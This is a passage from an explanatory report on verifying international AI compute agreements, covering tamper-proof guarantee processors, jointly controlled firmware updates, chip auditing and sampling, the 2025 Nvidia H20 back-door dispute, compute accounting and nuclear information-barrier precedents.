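Of the methods in *International Agreements*' table, taps are the most similar to a more ambitious proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which could confirm, for example, that training a model took less computation than the treaty allows, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its keys. States could also have it destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

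In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) say that how strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. To verify past work, it only has to show visible signs of tampering, which inspectors can find later. To guarantee future behaviour, it has to disable the chip if someone tampers with it, because a state that has decided to break the treaty openly will not mind leaving signs.

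Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then need 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Even if manufacturers had started when the study appeared in April 2025, the transition would have finished between about the start of 2029 and 2033. Adding a version to existing servers would be faster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one in under two years. But an added device might be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip than a built-in one.

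#### Two processors that must agree

If neither side will accept a processor that the other designed, the device could contain one from each. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, outline how two rival blocs might do this:

1. The blocs agree on a specification for the guarantee processor.
2. Each bloc designs and makes its own version.
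3. Both processors receive the same data and calculate an output.
4. A comparison mechanism releases the output if the two match, and otherwise locks the device.

Under this all-of-two rule, the device releases an output only if both blocs' processors produce the same one. A back door in one processor therefore cannot make the device issue a false statement or hide secret data in its output, although that processor might still leak data through radio signals or timing. Countries outside both blocs can rely on the device as long as they do not expect the blocs to collude. However, either processor can stop the device, so a bloc could hide a trigger in its own processor and use it to shut down its rival's data centres in a crisis.

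Both blocs must still trust the comparison mechanism and the enclosure around it, because anyone who can reach that mechanism can make it approve a false output. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one made by each bloc. A bloc that knew a secret way through its own enclosure would still have to get through its rival's. The comparison mechanism is then the only part the blocs cannot simply duplicate. It might be simple enough for both to examine completely, but Aarne and Petrie do not settle the engineering.

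They also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for its rival's chips, because the bloc making them would want them to be as strong as possible. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because its maker could use a hidden flaw to restrict the rival's chips.

#### Who can change the rules

The treaty's rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever can sign an update can change what every device allows. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every member of a small group of major states has to sign each update. The alternative is a k-of-n scheme. If there are ten votes and a change needs seven, a state with four votes can block it, but the others can outvote a state with three. They could then, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Powerful states would therefore probably insist on a veto.

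Each update would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using old rules. But a state could then refuse to sign the next update and threaten to let every device in the world lock. The threat would be especially dangerous if that state had found a way to keep its own chips running.

Letting a smaller group extend the current rules would remove this threat but allow another kind of cheating. A state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. One remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so a secret signature would leave a gap in the sequence.

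### Checking that a chip matches its design

Both sides could start from an open design, such as OpenTitan, which is a security chip, or Caliptra, a security block that manufacturers can build into larger data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie name these two designs as possible starting points because commercial designs often sacrifice security for an early release and are hard to separate from a company's other secrets.

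Readers of a published design may still not understand the reasons for every choice in it. Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers, was public. But whoever chose certain constants in it could have picked them in a way that made its output predictable to them, and many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency did so. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the two sides to design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to each other.

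Even a perfect chip design gives no protection if the factory makes a different chip. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit. The most direct check is to strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit from the images and compare it with the published design. This process destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details a few nanometres wide.

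Baker and colleagues suggest stripping several copies to different depths in parallel, or examining only the security block. In the second case, inspectors would also have to establish that the block controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. Someone must then load the keys, and the designer must lose its usual power to sign new firmware, because it could otherwise corrupt a correctly made chip after the inspection.

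#### How many chips to examine

Inspectors can take apart only a few chips, so they have to choose them at random. If each device has a probability s of selection and a batch contains m altered devices, the chance that inspectors pick at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With s = 1/1,000 and m = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows how the result depends on the two numbers:

| Altered devices | Inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 | Inspectors examine 1 in 100 |
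|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

These are the chances of picking an altered device, which inspectors must then recognise as altered. If they recognise altered devices only half the time, the 63% falls to 39%.

Sampling works well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to train a large model in secret, but it is almost useless if the state needs only one altered device, which Aarne and Petrie say could be enough to steal a powerful model's weights. Sampling more devices is also expensive. If the devices cost as much as H100s and each examination destroyed one, checking 1 in 1,000 of 4 million devices would destroy $120 million of hardware, and checking 1 in 100 would destroy $1.2 billion.

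### China, Nvidia and the location of chips

A 2025 dispute showed how hard it is to settle suspicions about a chip that only its maker fully understands. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to include tracking features, but published no technical evidence of a back door.

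Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors that would allow remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer argued publicly that building in back doors or "kill switches" would be dangerous because hackers could use them too. The denial may well be true, but Nvidia keeps its designs secret, so China had no practical way to confirm it.

The US proposal that worried China was the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible ways of tracking chips under the bill: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

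A check of a chip's location can use the speed of light. Suppose a trusted server sends a chip a nonce and gets a signed reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracts the chip's key could spoof its location, for example by answering from a computer near the server while the chip runs elsewhere. Attackers with physical access have already extracted keys from other processors.

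In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

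At that point the act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence package. These may not be the same three bills. The main chip-export bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

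A location check only reports where a chip is, while a kill switch can turn it off, but a buyer who cannot inspect the chip has to trust the seller about which one it contains. China has good reason to object to a feature that the US alone controls, even if it works exactly as Congress intends. The flexHEG designs are meant to meet this objection with open hardware and shared control over updates, neither of which was part of the dispute over the H20.

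### Work that nobody declares

Even if the chips and their keys were trustworthy, correct attestations would not show that the owner had declared every job. In the earlier data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the owner could declare every job on 9,900 of them, each of which would attest correctly, and use the other 100 for undeclared training. At full speed, those 100 would reach the proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. Training usually achieves only about half of a chip's maximum speed, so 230 days is more realistic.

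Baker and colleagues' scheme does not promise to catch this, because it covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Their method for finding undeclared work is compute accounting, which resembles checking a company's sales against its stock. Inspectors work out how many chip-hours were available and how many the declared jobs should have used:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

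Utilisation is the share of the maximum speed that the software really achieves. Suppose the 10,000 GPUs run for 1,000 hours, which makes 10 million chip-hours, and the owner declares 1.782 × 10²⁵ operations. At maximum speed a chip performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The result depends heavily on the inspectors' estimate of utilisation:

| Estimated utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Conclusion |
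|---|---|---|
| 49% | 10.1 million | More than the chips could have worked |
| 50% | 9.9 million | 1% missing |
| 51% | 9.7 million | 3% missing |

An error of one percentage point is enough to hide the 100 GPUs or to make an honest owner look guilty. When Meta trained Llama 3, the time of day alone changed the speed by 1–2%. Power measurements could narrow the range, but the relationship between a chip's power use and its calculations is complicated too. Records signed by the chips would be precise enough to find the missing 1%, but if the suspect influences the chip vendor, they are also the evidence it could most easily forge.

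Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but a slow external link that could handle answering users' questions but not joining a large training run. This would make it much harder to combine thousands of chips in secret. It would not restrict the 100 GPUs in the example, which fit inside a single group.

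#### A data centre that both sides trust

Compute accounting also needs proof that the declared jobs are real. Otherwise, a cheater could invent a harmless job to explain the hours spent on a forbidden one. Inspectors can rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training and compare the results, but the owner will not send its model to a rival's computers, and the rival will not trust a rerun on the owner's computers.

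Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of a small cluster between the two states. The inspecting state supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the surrounding room. To prevent leaks, it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets out only a short answer, such as whether the job complied.

The inspecting state would still have to watch for misleading code. A program described as training could copy finished weights out of its data file and would give the same result every time inspectors repeated it. Inspectors might also need the same type of chip as the owner to reproduce the owner's results, and the owner's allies may have designed that chip. Imitating an AI chip in software on trusted hardware would be about 10,000 times slower, according to one of the experts interviewed, so it is practical only for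 very small samples.

Harack, Trager and colleagues also make a mutually verified data centre central to their plan in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons, which move around and contain military secrets. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" but think strong verification is feasible with enough political will. These judgements are not fully independent, because Harack's co-authors include Scher, Aarne and one of Baker's co-authors.

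If states needed an agreement before the verification technology was finished, they could rely on more intrusive inspections instead. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Counting would show how many chips there are and whether any have been removed, but little about what they are computing. Early agreements would therefore be easier to verify if they limited the number of chips rather than their use.

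### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear rivals have faced a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements inside a closed box and shows only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged the light, and the owner has to trust that the box does not store the measurements.

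Russian and American laboratories worked together on such a device, called AVNG, which Russian scientists built at Sarov and demonstrated in 2009. It checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount of it. The demonstration used unclassified plutonium samples, and the device could report on them without displaying the underlying measurements. The demonstration did not test whether either government would accept the result for a real warhead.

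Britain and Norway also developed an information barrier together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and British inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The exercise suggested that two countries could design an instrument jointly and use it without exposing secrets. They still needed a convincing way for both sides to confirm that the instrument in use was the one they had agreed on.

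One approach is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried another in 2019, building a measuring device around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, and they are large enough to examine with an ordinary microscope. Its makers also had no reason to hide a back door for a warhead inspection decades later.

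The nuclear precedent is encouraging for simple instruments such as power meters, which rivals could build together, choose at random and take apart. The nuclear devices were possible to check because they were simple, so the precedent is less encouraging for computers that must analyse an entire training run. A warhead is also in one place at a time, while someone can copy a model's weights to another building before the inspection starts. Information barriers cannot reveal an undeclared warhead even if every declared container passes inspection, a gap that resembles the problem of undeclared GPUs.
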